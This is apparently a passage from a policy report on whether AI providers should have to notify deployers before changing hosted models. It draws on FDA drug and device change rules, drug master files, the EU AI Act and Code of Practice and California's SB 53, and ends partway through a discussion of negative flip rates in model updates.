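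Preparing these filings apparently also discouraged companies from replacing old equipment and modernising production, so rules meant to protect quality may have held back improvements in it. Helen Winkle, a senior FDA official, acknowledged in 2007 that the agency felt the rules lacked flexibility. A notification duty for AI models could also hold back improvements if it made providers slower to fix small faults.

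FDA was then proposing to start again with new rules, but the eCFR version of the regulation from August 2026 still uses "moderate potential" as the test for the middle tracks.

The filings seem to have been more useful for biologics than for other drugs. FDA's drug centre rejected only a handful of the supplements for moderate changes to drugs. For biologics, about 20% of changes after approval raised questions and led FDA to ask for more data. AI models are probably more like biologics in this respect, since small changes in how a provider trains or runs a model can have effects that are hard to predict.

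### When a supplier changes an ingredient

Many drug companies buy the active ingredient, the capsule or the vial from another company. They are in roughly the same position as an AI deployer, because a supplier can change something their product depends on. The supplier may also want to keep its methods secret, even from its customers.

US law deals with this through the *drug master file*, a confidential file that the supplier can voluntarily submit to FDA. The supplier writes a letter authorising a customer to rely on the file, and the customer refers to it in its own application without seeing its contents. A master file is "never approved or disapproved", according to FDA's *Drug Master Files* (1989), and FDA reviews one only when an application relies on it.

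Under section 314.420(c), which FindLaw reproduces, a master file holder who "adds, changes, or deletes any information" in the file must notify in writing each person authorised to refer to that information. The regulation has no exception for small changes. It also sets no deadline and does not require notice before the change.

The timing of notice appears only in FDA's 1989 guideline, which is not binding. It advises suppliers to give notice "well before making the change", so that customers have time to amend their applications. It also refers to "pertinent" changes, which is narrower than the regulation's "any information". A draft replacement, FDA's *Drug Master Files* (2019), keeps most of the older text.

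A supplier that makes a change amends its master file and writes to its customers. Each customer decides which reporting category the change falls into for its own drug and notifies FDA if necessary, as Camargo's *Looking for clarification on reporting post approval changes to a drug substance* (2018) explains. A moderate or major change may need two filings, an amendment from the supplier and a supplement from the drug company. The supplier doesn't have to know how much the change matters to every product that contains its ingredient, because its customers work that out.

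For AI models, this suggests that the provider would describe the change and each deployer would decide how serious it was for its own product, rather than the provider alone assigning the tier. A hospital might retest everything after a change that a games company could ignore. The weakness of this approach is that many deployers, unlike drug companies, don't employ people to assess such changes.

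Suppliers also have to keep a list of everyone they have authorised, so they know whom to write to. Johnson (2026), a supervisor at FDA, reminded them of this duty in a presentation. An AI provider has the addresses of its direct customers but may not know who has built a product on top of a customer's product.

Master files let a supplier give notice of changes without revealing its secrets. If FDA finds a fault in a file, it sends the details only to the supplier and tells the drug company the general subject. An AI provider that objects to announcing changes because its training methods are confidential would have to explain why a similar arrangement could not work for it. FDA raised the idea of master files for AI models in 2026.

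According to RAPS, an industry group, CPC, complained that when FDA discusses a fault with a supplier, it sometimes tells the company whose product is under review late or not at all. The group suggested that FDA notify the company within a day and pass on the supplier's deadline for replying, without revealing proprietary details.

FDA also makes an important exception for biologics. It has generally not let a company that holds a biologic licence rely on somebody else's master file for the active substance, because it expects the company to know and control how the product is made. If models resemble biologics, this practice counts against letting a hospital or bank build a high-risk product on a model it knows little about, even if the provider announces changes promptly.

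### Notice as a contract term

The International Pharmaceutical Excipients Council (IPEC), a trade body, devised a more detailed system for makers of *excipients*, the inactive ingredients that give a tablet its bulk or coating. It first published its guide to significant changes in 2000. Before that, manufacturers often made changes that could seriously affect a customer's product without the customer knowing beforehand, according to Pharmaceutical Technology's *The New 2014 IPEC Significant Change Guide* (2015). Deployers have made much the same complaint about AI models.

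The guide becomes binding largely through contracts. IPEC Europe's *Updated* recommends it as the basis for notification terms in supply and quality agreements. USP's *Significant Change for Bulk Pharmaceutical Excipients*, a chapter of the US pharmacopoeia (the official book of drug standards), makes the same recommendation for its own text. A buyer with enough bargaining power can therefore secure a contractual right to notice without waiting for a new law.

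Under the 2014 version, a manufacturer with a planned change goes through four steps:

1. It identifies the type of change from a list of nine, which includes a new site, new equipment and new raw materials.
2. It assesses the likely effects against eleven criteria, among them the excipient's chemical properties and its performance in the finished medicine.
3. It classifies the change as significant or not significant.
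4. It notifies customers if necessary.

Earlier versions had three levels: minor, possibly significant and always significant. Many people were unsure how to define or treat a change on the middle level, so IPEC removed that level. FDA had also asked for a yes-or-no answer as early as 2006. Some changes, such as a move to a new manufacturing site, still count as significant automatically. In less obvious cases, the manufacturer must decide whether the change is significant and, if it decides the change is not, justify that with data.

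Drug companies had trouble with FDA's moderate category for much the same reason. A regulator may need a middle category anyway, because it has to decide which changes deserve a waiting period. But a deployer mainly needs to know whether to retest its product, so two levels of notice might work better for deployers than three or four.

The 2014 guide also changed how manufacturers should judge the size of a change, telling them to compare the new material with the excipient's *historical norms*, meaning all the data they have gathered on it over time. Many had previously treated a change as insignificant if the excipient still met its specification, even when some of its properties had moved far from their usual values.

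The same approach would have picked up GPT-4's changed answers on the medical licensing exam, even though the overall score fell only slightly. Comparing an AI model with its past behaviour is also practical because it doesn't require first agreeing on how the model ought to behave.

IPEC revised the guide again in 2023 but left its content largely unchanged. Neither version requires the manufacturer to wait for a customer's consent, so a customer that wants a veto has to negotiate one.

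### What a model lacks

Under drug law, a drug has an approved baseline, a written specification and a limited set of uses, all of which most AI models lack.

FDA compares every change with the application it approved. Most AI models have never gone through such an approval, so they have no official version for a later filing to supplement.

A drug's specification lists the tests used to check whether the product has changed and sets limits for their results. No comparable document sets how often a model may refuse sensitive questions, so when GPT-4 began refusing more of them in 2023, there was no agreed range to compare its refusal rate with.

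FDA also approves a drug for particular uses, which helps it decide what counts as harm. A single AI model, however, may write code, summarise medical notes and answer bank customers' questions. A stricter safety classifier might make the model safer for the general public but less useful to a company that tests computer security. Tightening a model's restrictions can also stop a deployer's product from working, whereas tightening a limit in drug law is usually a minor change because the product still meets the old limit.

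A related difficulty, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute, is that the source of a risk in a foundation model (a general-purpose model on which others build products) is often unclear. The institute accepts that regulators can approve even widely used medical technology in advance, because they understand how it might cause harm and can step in before the company distributes it. But a foundation model's ability to write convincing scam e-mails might come from its training data, from the way the provider released it or from a product somebody built on it. A regulator reviewing only the model could miss the problem, and one reviewing only the finished products might find it too late.

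Speed is another obstacle to requiring approval before an update. DeepSeek's V3.1-Terminus answered requests to deepseek-chat for one week, while FDA's target for reviewing most prior-approval supplements in 2006 was four months. But a provider can restore an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, far more quickly than a drug company can retrieve pills from pharmacies and homes. This makes it less important to approve every serious change in advance, although a rollback cannot undo harm the update has already done.

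### Building a baseline

Drug regulators also acquired these tools over time. In 1937, a medicine containing an untested, poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people in the United States. The next year, Congress began requiring a review before drugs could be sold. In 1962, it began requiring companies to provide substantial evidence that their drugs worked.

The Ada Lovelace Institute draws on this history to argue that regulators can learn what to require by reviewing products. In its account, FDA starts with a broad criterion, such as whether a drug harms the body, and sets more specific requirements as companies submit evidence. An AI regulator could likewise begin with light conditions for approval and strong disclosure rules, then set fixed thresholds once people agree on good tests.

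This is a reasonable answer to the lack of a specification, but there is little evidence yet that it would work for AI. The study is based on a review of existing research and interviews with 20 experts. Its main model is the FDA's treatment of the riskiest medical software, which normally has a defined medical purpose. The institute also warns that high compliance costs could favour large companies, and that regulators might come to depend on the industry for expertise.

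But a duty to notify deployers needs less than the institute proposes. FDA approval establishes that a drug is acceptable and fixes the version against which the company must measure later changes. A provider can give notice of a change even if nobody has judged the old model safe, as long as there is a record of the old model. A dated snapshot with published test results could serve as that record. If the provider can change other parts of the service under the same name, the record would have to cover those too.

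The lack of a baseline is a more serious problem for a tier that requires prior approval. To approve a new version, a regulator would need some idea of what level of risk was acceptable, not just evidence that the version differed from the last one. The drug model therefore supports advance notice better than it supports a general requirement for permission.

A model's many uses are easier to regulate if responsibility is divided. Under the institute's proposal, one regulator would examine the risks a model poses in every use, while existing regulators for fields such as health and energy would examine particular uses. An energy regulator, for example, would still have to approve a model for use in a critical energy system, but its review would be easier if the model had already passed a general one. Excipient makers face a similar problem, since the same ingredient can go into many medicines.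 Under their guide, they should consider how well they understand their customers' products when deciding whether a change is significant. By the same principle, a provider that knew little about how deployers used its model would have a reason to notify them more often.

The institute also recommends that developers document planned and foreseeable changes and share them with companies further down the supply chain. Regulators would have to define which changes this covered, while protecting trade secrets. Significant changes could lead to extra safety checks, such as an outside audit. But the institute warns that companies may underreport changes when reporting is expensive. This has happened in aviation, where admitting to a change can mean paying for retraining.

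## What current AI rules and proposals require when a model changes

European Union law already gives deployers a right to some of the information that the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted developers to share. California requires a public report when a company releases a substantially modified frontier model, and the FDA is considering how medical device makers should handle changes to AI models they don't control. But none of these rules or proposals requires a provider to give deployers a set amount of notice before changing a model. The strictest rules require reports to a regulator about large-scale dangers, and deployers whose products break would rarely see those reports.

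### Documentation for deployers in the EU

Article 53(1)(b) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, to write documentation for companies that intend to build these models into their own AI systems. Providers must keep the documentation up to date and make it available to those companies. It must give them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations.

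Annex XII of the Act lists the minimum contents, including the model's intended tasks, release date, architecture, number of parameters, licence, the format and maximum size of its inputs and outputs, and the types of training data. The list doesn't include test scores, refusal rates or formatting habits, so a provider could retrain a model to behave quite differently and have little to change in its Annex XII entries. The general duty to explain capabilities and limitations might cover such a change, but Article 53 doesn't specify how large a change must be to require an update to the documentation, or how quickly the provider must make that update.

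The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for providers to meet these obligations. Under Measure 1.1 of the European Commission's *Transparency Chapter*, a provider that signs the Code must update its documentation to reflect relevant changes, "including in relation to updated versions of the same model". It must also keep the earlier documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market. Regulators can therefore see a dated record of what the provider said about each version. The Code guarantees deployers only the latest documentation, so a deployer that wants to compare versions should save its own copies.

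Under Measure 1.2, the provider publishes contact details for information requests and gives deployers the parts of the documentation intended for them. If a deployer needs more information to understand the model or comply with the Act, the provider must answer within 14 days except in unusual circumstances, though it can still protect its trade secrets.

This helps a deployer that already suspects a change and knows what to ask, but it does much less for one that hasn't noticed a silent update. Fourteen days is also slow for this industry. If DeepSeek had worked to that deadline in September 2025, a deployer that asked about V3.1-Terminus on the day of its release could have received the answer a week after the model was gone.

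OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the part on safety. Providers that haven't signed must still comply with Article 53, but they can do so another way, and the 14-day deadline doesn't bind them.

### Safety reports to the AI Office

The EU's most demanding provisions on updates apply to models with *systemic risk*, roughly the most advanced models, whose misuse or failure could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. The experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow these provisions, but warned that the computing threshold might soon cover hundreds of models.

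A provider that has signed this chapter writes a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report explains why the provider considers the model's systemic risks acceptable. Under Measure 7.6, the provider must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" this explanation. The Code gives several examples:

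- The model's capabilities or tendencies have changed materially, or will change, because of further training, new tools or more computing power per answer.
- People are using the model in materially different ways or have built it into different systems.
- The model, or a similar one, has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
- New evidence or better test methods suggest that the original assessment was wrong.

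Under these triggers, a provider might have to reassess a model after giving it a new tool or letting it reason for much longer, even if its weights have not changed.

If a deliberate change triggers a report update, the provider must first repeat the full risk assessment, and it must finish both before releasing the change. It identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats these steps. It can reuse earlier work that is still valid.

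The AI Office doesn't have to approve the change and may learn of it only afterwards. Measure 7.7 gives the provider five business days after confirming an updated report to share it with the office. The provider can delay by up to 15 business days if the office considers it to be acting in good faith and the provider sends an interim report without delay. US drug law also lets companies report minor changes after making them. The EU's reporting deadline is much shorter, but it allows providers to report afterwards even for the AI changes it takes most seriously.

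In each Model Report, the provider must also describe to the AI Office, in general terms, how it plans to develop the model over the next six months and how future versions may differ in what they can do and how they tend to behave. Deployers would find this rough advance notice useful, but the Code requires providers to publish only summaries of their reports, and only where necessary.

Measure 7.6 would probably not have prevented the harm from the flattering version of GPT-4o. OpenAI didn't expect that update to change much, so it would have had no clear grounds for a new assessment before release. The measure also would not have covered GPT-4's new formatting marks in 2023, because a broken product is not a systemic risk. A provider could fully comply with the safety chapter without telling deployers about changes of this kind.

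### Reporting at fixed intervals

Even if nothing triggers an update, the Code requires a provider to send the AI Office a new Model Report at least every six months for each of its most capable models. The provider can skip this report in three cases: the model's capabilities, tendencies and means of acting have not changed since the last report, the provider will release a more capable model within a month, or the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every systemic risk the provider has identified.

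To use the last exemption, the provider compares the model with a "safe reference model" and justifies the comparison in its report. Broadly, the newer model must do no better than the older one on quick tests of dangerous abilities, and the provider must know of no other difference likely to raise the risk. This saves work on models that pose no new danger to the public. But the comparison is little help in judging whether a deployer can switch to the newer model without problems, since a model can be as safe as its predecessor and still break the deployer's software.

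An earlier draft of the Code would have required companies to report every six months on whether they were following their safety frameworks and whether those frameworks were adequate. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, an unsigned submission in the German parliament's lobby register, argued that this schedule had no connection to risk and would divert safety engineers and researchers into writing redundant documents. It proposed that providers instead update their reports when a model's risk profile changed in a major way.

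That objection is fair for a report on a model that hasn't changed, but the final Code no longer requires one. A rule that relies only on major shifts depends on somebody noticing them, and OpenAI's models picked up their goblin habit too gradually to be noticed that way. A provider might also judge each of ten updates to be minor and never compare the tenth with the model it had before the first. A fixed reporting date forces that comparison. It is also easier to enforce, because a regulator can see that a report is late without knowing anything about the model.

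However, reports every six months are too infrequent to help deployers. The name deepseek-chat pointed to four new versions between late August and early December 2025. Regular reports make more sense as a backup check for the regulator, alongside a separate notice to deployers for each change.

### When a modified model counts as a new one

Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of the modified version, with a provider's obligations, if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the company can't find out that figure and the original has systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>. A hospital that trained a frontier model further on its own letters would use far less computing power than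 that.

The test determines which company must provide the documentation. It doesn't apply to a provider that updates its own model, because the guidelines treat it as the same model whatever the provider does to it after the main training run. Under this approach, the retrained V4-Flash that DeepSeek released in July 2026 would still have counted as the same model.

Computing power would be a poor test for a notification duty anyway. Anthropic's instruction to write less involved no training at all.

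Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that neither the guidelines nor the Act makes clear who must ensure that a model complies after a modification below the threshold. The law firm warns that perhaps nobody would update the documentation, which could defeat the purpose of the Act's transparency rules. A bank that bought a customised model from an intermediary might have accurate documents about the original model but none about the one it was using.

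Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could begin to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The fines are for breaches of the Act, so a provider that took 20 days to answer a deployer would break its promise under the Code but not necessarily the law.

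### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a trigger closer to what a deployer would want. A developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, counting any later training.

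The report must give the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions on use. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer can put all this in the system card, the long safety document that companies often publish with a new model.

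Deployers can therefore read about a substantial modification without asking, but they have to check the website because the developer has no duty to notify them directly. The report can appear at the same time as the change, which leaves no time for testing beforehand, and it does not have to describe changes in the model's ordinary behaviour.

SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial enough to require a report. Each developer therefore sets its own threshold, which others can criticise and use to check whether the developer keeps to it. California has no counterpart to the FDA's lists of examples for drug changes, so two developers could treat the same kind of update differently. Both would probably set their thresholds with dangerous abilities in mind,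 since the law concerns catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which both take effect at the start of 2027, follow California's general approach of requiring developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

California also has rules for its own agencies when they buy generative AI. The State of California's *Contract monitoring and evaluation of GenAI technology* requires contract managers to check the technology's output continuously for inaccuracies, made-up content and bias. If a contract went through a consultation with the state's technology department, the state must evaluate it again when it needs an amendment. Continuous checking is demanding for a contract manager who doesn't know when the model behind the product will change. With notice of changes,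 agencies would at least know when to check more closely.

### Agreed plans for changing medical devices

FDA has dealt with changing AI products for longer than the AI Office has existed. Its predetermined change control plans, which spare device makers a new submission for changes that FDA has agreed to in advance, have three parts:

1. A description of the changes the maker intends to make.
2. A protocol for each change, which sets out the data, the tests, the results the device must achieve and how the maker will roll the change out.
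3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

Suppose a company sells software that looks for collapsed lungs on X-rays. The company's plan might allow it to retrain the software on images from more hospitals, as long as the software still finds at least a set share of cases in a fixed group of test images. If the new version passes, the company can release it without another submission. If it fails, or if the company also wants the software to detect pneumonia, the plan doesn't apply.

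Congress gave FDA explicit authority for these plans in December 2022. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) dates the first ones to as early as 2020, so FDA was approving them before it had a specific law or guidance for them. The law lets FDA require a plan to include notification if the device doesn't work as intended after a change.

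The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems that continue to learn in use. If the maker specified a change at the first assessment, the change doesn't count as a "substantial modification" and doesn't require a new assessment.

Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and colleagues found in *Regulating AI Adaptation* (2024) that fewer than 2% of the AI devices FDA had authorised reported an update that involved retraining on new data, while nearly a quarter reported updates that added functions or marketing claims. They also tested software for detecting collapsed lungs, whose accuracy could fall sharply at a new hospital. Retraining on local images restored its accuracy there but made it perform worse at the original hospital. An update can therefore improve a product for one customer and make it worse for another, even when both use it for the same purpose.

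Most of those devices ran models that their makers controlled. A maker that builds on a hosted frontier model faces much more frequent changes, and the model's provider decides when they happen.

### When another company changes the model

A change plan requires the maker to know roughly what it will change. A maker that uses a hosted model can't list the provider's future updates, but it could plan its response to them, such as keeping the device on a pinned snapshot until the next one passes the agreed tests. Even then, a new safety classifier or routing rule could affect patients before the maker had tested it.

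FDA recognised the general difficulty in an earlier paper, which noted that generative AI products may often use "models that are meant to change rapidly and often". On 18 August 2026, it asked for advice on this and many other issues in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions. Comments were due by 19 October. The paper sets no policy, and FDA left open whether it has the legal authority to do what the paper describes. Binding rules could be a long way off. FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, and Covington notes that the main guidance took years to follow.

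FDA's discussion paper sorts devices by risk on a grid. One axis is how independently the software acts, from offering information to acting without supervision, and the other is how much harm a wrong answer could do. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) goes through FDA's examples. Suggesting a cream for poison ivy is low-risk, whereas advising someone with chest pain on whether to go to an emergency department is high-risk, even though the software only gives information in both cases.

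The FDA would evaluate the finished device, "and not the foundation model standing alone". The same update to a frontier model could therefore require a lot of work from the maker of a chest-pain tool and almost none from the maker of a poison-ivy tool. Suppliers of drug ingredients and their customers divide the work in much the same way.

According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), FDA distinguishes changes that the device maker starts, changes that come from a model's continuing evolution, and changes that a third-party model developer makes. FDA is considering controls that range from having the maker record a change in its own quality system to requiring FDA's authorisation before the change takes effect. Change plans could cover some of the changes in between. After a modification, the device could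 repeat the benchmark tests it took before it went on sale.

Advance authorisation would be difficult when a model provider makes the change. The device maker can't seek authorisation for a change it hasn't heard about, and FDA regulates the device, not the model. The device maker's only practical way to comply might be to stay on the old version until FDA authorises the new one, which requires the provider to keep the old version running.

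In Question 24, FDA asks how device makers should detect and respond to changes in third-party models. Covington reports that FDA mentions contracts and technical controls as possible methods. A contract could require the provider to announce updates or keep a snapshot available for a minimum period. Technical controls could include pinning the model version and retesting regularly.

Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get such devices through FDA, had asked the agency a version of this question in October 2024. It asked whether rerunning a device's tests every night would be enough to catch changes that a cloud company made to its model without notice. Nightly tests would catch a large change within a day, though some patients might have received the new answers by then. A small change could go unnoticed for longer unless the test set was very large. Innolitics advises device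 makers to negotiate pinning and notice of changes with their model suppliers without waiting for FDA. It sells services in this area, but the advice seems sound for any deployer with enough bargaining power to follow it.

Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, identifies a weakness in the FDA's existing rules. The agency's quality regulation requires new tests when a released device's design changes, but a generative AI device may drift without any distinct design change. A silent update also fits the rule badly, because the device maker didn't design the change and may not know about it.

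These gaps matter more because FDA is considering accepting more uncertainty about a device before it goes on sale if the maker monitors it more closely afterwards, with repeated benchmark tests, clinician reviews of real answers, and checks for declining performance. Innolitics strongly favours this trade, partly because early studies can bankrupt a small company before it has any revenue. Lenz doubts it will happen, because FDA has suggested similar trades before and been reluctant to make them. If FDA goes ahead, patients' safety will depend more on makers noticing changes quickly, which will strengthen the case for requiring model providers to announce them.

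### A master file for frontier models

FDA also suggested a voluntary *Foundation Model Device Master File*. It would work much like a drug master file, with the model developer as supplier and device makers as customers. The file would not authorise the model for any use, and each device maker would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective.

FDA's list of possible contents, as quoted by Innolitics, includes the model's architecture, the origins of its training data, its known failures in health care, test results for different groups of patients, its safeguards and "update notification commitments". These commitments matter most to deployers, and are the closest that any of these rules or proposals comes to advance notice from the provider to the companies that build on its model.

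The voluntary file would still reach only medical device makers whose model provider chose to submit one. FDA acknowledges that model developers have "limited incentive to disclose" this information, and asks in Question 25 what would make a voluntary file useful. A provider that earns most of its money from programmers has little reason to accept new obligations for a few device companies. Innolitics thinks some providers might do so to attract health-care customers.

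The provider would presumably also write its own commitments and could make them vague. If FDA has the authority, it could avoid this by imposing the same duty to notify customers that comes with a drug master file, so that notice would no longer depend on what the provider chose to promise.

### Responses to FDA's paper

FDA received more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Groups representing health-care providers want FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and effectiveness of generative AI medical devices, Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*. The groups argue that these companies are best equipped to evaluate the tools they make.

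This is a persuasive reason not to leave the job to doctors, who can hardly retest a device between patients. But a device built on a hosted model is made by both a device company, which knows how clinicians use the product, and a model provider, which knows what it has changed in the model. If FDA made only the device company responsible, that company would have a strong reason to demand notice of model changes in its contract, but a start-up might not be able to get such a term from a provider the size of Google.

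The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) speaks for device makers, model providers and health systems, so the Chamber's members would both give and receive notices under any notification duty. The Chamber supports organising risk around the two axes but worries that, with sharp boundaries, a small difference in how a company describes its device could lead to a much heavier burden, and that companies would then design around the boundary rather than the risk. It asks FDA for objective criteria and worked examples, and wants requirements to rise gradually with risk.

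Tiers for model updates would also tempt providers to split one large update into several small ones, each just below the threshold for early notice. Counting all changes since the last notice together would make this harder. Requirements that increase gradually are more difficult to build into a notification duty because a provider either sends a notice or doesn't, though the amount of advance warning could vary.

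In April 2025, well before the August paper, the Consumer Technology Association (CTA 2025) asked FDA to clarify what it expected from devices that use another company's general-purpose model. In a separate letter, CTA warned that rules designed for physical devices could hold back "rapid safety updates". This is a good argument against making every change wait for approval, but a weaker one against telling device makers what changed.

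An earlier FDA consultation on how AI devices perform in everyday use produced a similar division. MedTech Dive reported that patients wanted stronger reporting after devices go on sale, and that medical groups thought manufacturers should be responsible for it. Device companies opposed universal monitoring requirements and preferred existing rules and a risk-based approach. Their position closely resembles the objection to six-monthly reports in Europe. Tiered notices would partly address this concern because they would require little or nothing for low-risk changes.

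### The rules side by side

| Rule or proposal | What triggers it | Who is told | When | Do deployers hear without asking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53(1)(b) | The documentation is out of date | Companies building on the model | No stated deadline | Not necessarily |
| EU Code, Measures 1.1 and 1.2 | A relevant change, including a new version | Deployers, and the AI Office on request | Extra information within 14 days of a request | No alert required |
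| EU Code, Measures 7.6 and 7.7 | A material change to the case that systemic risks are acceptable | The AI Office | New assessment before a deliberate change; report within five business days of confirming it, with a possible delay of 15 | No |
| EU Code, regular reports | Six months since the last report, with exemptions | The AI Office | At least every six months | No |
| California's SB 53 | A new or "substantially modified" frontier model | The public | Before or at deployment | Yes, if they check the website |
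| FDA change control plan | A change listed in the plan | FDA, which reviews the plan | Before the first such change | Depends on the plan |
| FDA's proposed master file | Whatever updates the provider commits to announce | FDA and authorised device makers | Depends on the commitment | Possibly, but only device makers |

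## Deciding whether a change is major

Several of these rules depend on whether a change is "relevant", "material" or "substantial", and they mostly leave the provider to define these terms. A tiered duty needs a firmer test, because a provider that could call any change minor would have almost no duty to notify. The provider could sort changes by which part of the service it altered, by how much the model's behaviour changed, or by what could go wrong for users, but each method fails in some ordinary cases.

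### Three ways to sort a change

Sorting changes by **what the provider altered** is the easiest method, because the provider knows the answer before running any tests. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, lists several such measures, including the money, computing power and data used in a modification. It treats these as stand-ins for a change in behaviour, but concludes that nobody can rely on them without first running experiments on each way of modifying a model. It also points out that removing a skill from a model is much easier than adding one, so a modification that uses few resources can do a lot of damage.

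This method misclassifies Anthropic's instruction to write less, a single line that limited Claude to 25 words between uses of its tools and 100 words in a final answer unless the task needed more. The line took almost no resources to add, but Anthropic found that, in combination with other edits to the prompt, it made Claude worse at coding. The company identified the line only by deleting parts of the prompt one at a time and running a broader set of tests.

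Sorting by **how far behaviour moved** means running the same tests on the old and new versions and comparing the answers. This works for the prompt edit if the tests are broad enough, but it can miss a large change confined to a few situations. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) describes a fine-tuned model whose rate of recommending urgent care fell from 29.0% to 10.8%. If such questions made up 1% of a large test battery, the fall would change about 0.2% of all answers, so the update would look trivial.

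The result also depends on which part of the service the provider measures. *RAGFlip* (2026) examined upgrades to the retriever, the program that finds documents for a model to read. One new retriever missed the relevant passages that the old one had found for 143 questions, but the final answer got worse for only 24 of them, largely because the model had already been getting most of the others wrong. A provider that counted lost passages instead of worse answers would have overstated the harm to users about sixfold.

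Sorting by **what could go wrong in use** would rightly put the fall in urgent-care advice in a high tier. It can also identify changes that involve no new software. *Update Opacity* (2026) gives the example of a product that moves from supporting a person's decision to making it automatically.

But this method works much better for finished products than for the models they are built on. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that general-purpose models have no "intended purpose", and CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) makes the similar point that their risk class is hard to discern. If a provider assumed the most dangerous use, even OpenAI's work to make GPT-5.2 faster would count as major, because some hospital probably relies on the model. A provider that assumed a typical use would have dismissed GPT-4's new tendency to capitalise answers inside square brackets as minor.

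### Abraham and Bucknall's three triggers

In August 2026, Abraham and Bucknall proposed a scheme that combines the first two methods with a small part of the third. It replaces "material change" with three triggers, each with its own obligation.

| Trigger | When it applies | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Benchmark results shift beyond a set threshold, refusals change significantly on a fixed set of safety tests, or the model gains a dangerous capability it lacked before | Fully re-evaluate the model under Article 55 of the AI Act, which covers models with systemic risk, and possibly reconsider its classification under Article 25, on who bears a provider's responsibilities |
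| Drift | Behaviour on a large set of prompts moves beyond a calibrated threshold | Update the documentation that the EU's Code of Practice calls for |
| Component | The provider changes a system prompt, classifier, retrieval system, routing policy, tool access, computing budget or tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

Abraham and Bucknall give two examples of drift: a change in how often the model produces output in a required format, and a shift in the embeddings of its answers. Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. To detect a shift, a tester would compare the overall patterns in the embeddings of old and new answers to a fixed set of prompts.

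The component trigger would have covered Anthropic's one-line instruction without anyone having to prove that the instruction mattered. The drift trigger would have covered GPT-4's failure with square brackets, since nearly all its answers stopped matching the required format. It would have covered the fall in urgent-care advice only if the test prompts included enough questions about symptoms.

The list of components does not include weights, presumably because the capability and drift tests are meant to cover retraining. A retrained model that stayed below both thresholds might therefore require less disclosure than a reworded prompt, which seems backwards.

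Abraham and Bucknall call their numerical thresholds illustrative. They leave open which behaviours matter and how to calibrate the limits, and expect providers and regulators to negotiate both. The obligations they propose also differ from a notification duty, because none requires the provider to warn deployers before the change.

### Counting the answers that an update breaks

Any threshold for behaviour needs a unit. Average accuracy is a poor one, because new mistakes and new successes cancel out. A better candidate is the *negative flip rate*, which *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defined for computer vision:

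negative flip rate = (items the old version got right and the new version gets wrong) ÷ (all items)

Suppose a provider tests both versions of a model on 10,000 items.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 8,500 | 500 | 9,000 |
| **Old version wrong** | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| **Total** | 9,200 | 800 | 10,000 |

Accuracy rises from 90% to 92%, but the negative flip rate is 500 ÷ 10,000, or 5%. The update fixes 7% of the items and breaks 5%, and the change in accuracy reflects only the two-point difference.

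The newly wrong answers may also be concentrated in one subject. Suppose 400 of the 10,000 items involve medical coding, which means translating clinical notes into standard codes for billing and records, and 60 of the 500 newly wrong answers are among them. The negative flip rate is then 15% for medical coding, compared with 4.6% for everything else. A company that sold coding software to hospitals would experience the 15% rate after an update that the provider had truthfully described as an improvement.

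Researchers divide the number of errors an update introduces by different totals. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide by the number of items the old version got right, which would give 5.6% in this example. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) adds a measure called negative flip impact, the share of the new version's errors that the update introduced, which here is 500 out of 800, or 62.5%. A rule would have to specify which measure applies, because the same update could look mild by one and alarming by another.

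### Flips in real updates

Sheng and Lu tested five updates to openly available models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, far smaller than frontier models. The table shows their results on 3,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test covering many subjects. The flip rates are recalculated as a share of all questions.

| Update | Change in accuracy (points) | Newly wrong answers | Negative flip rate |
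|---|---|---|---|
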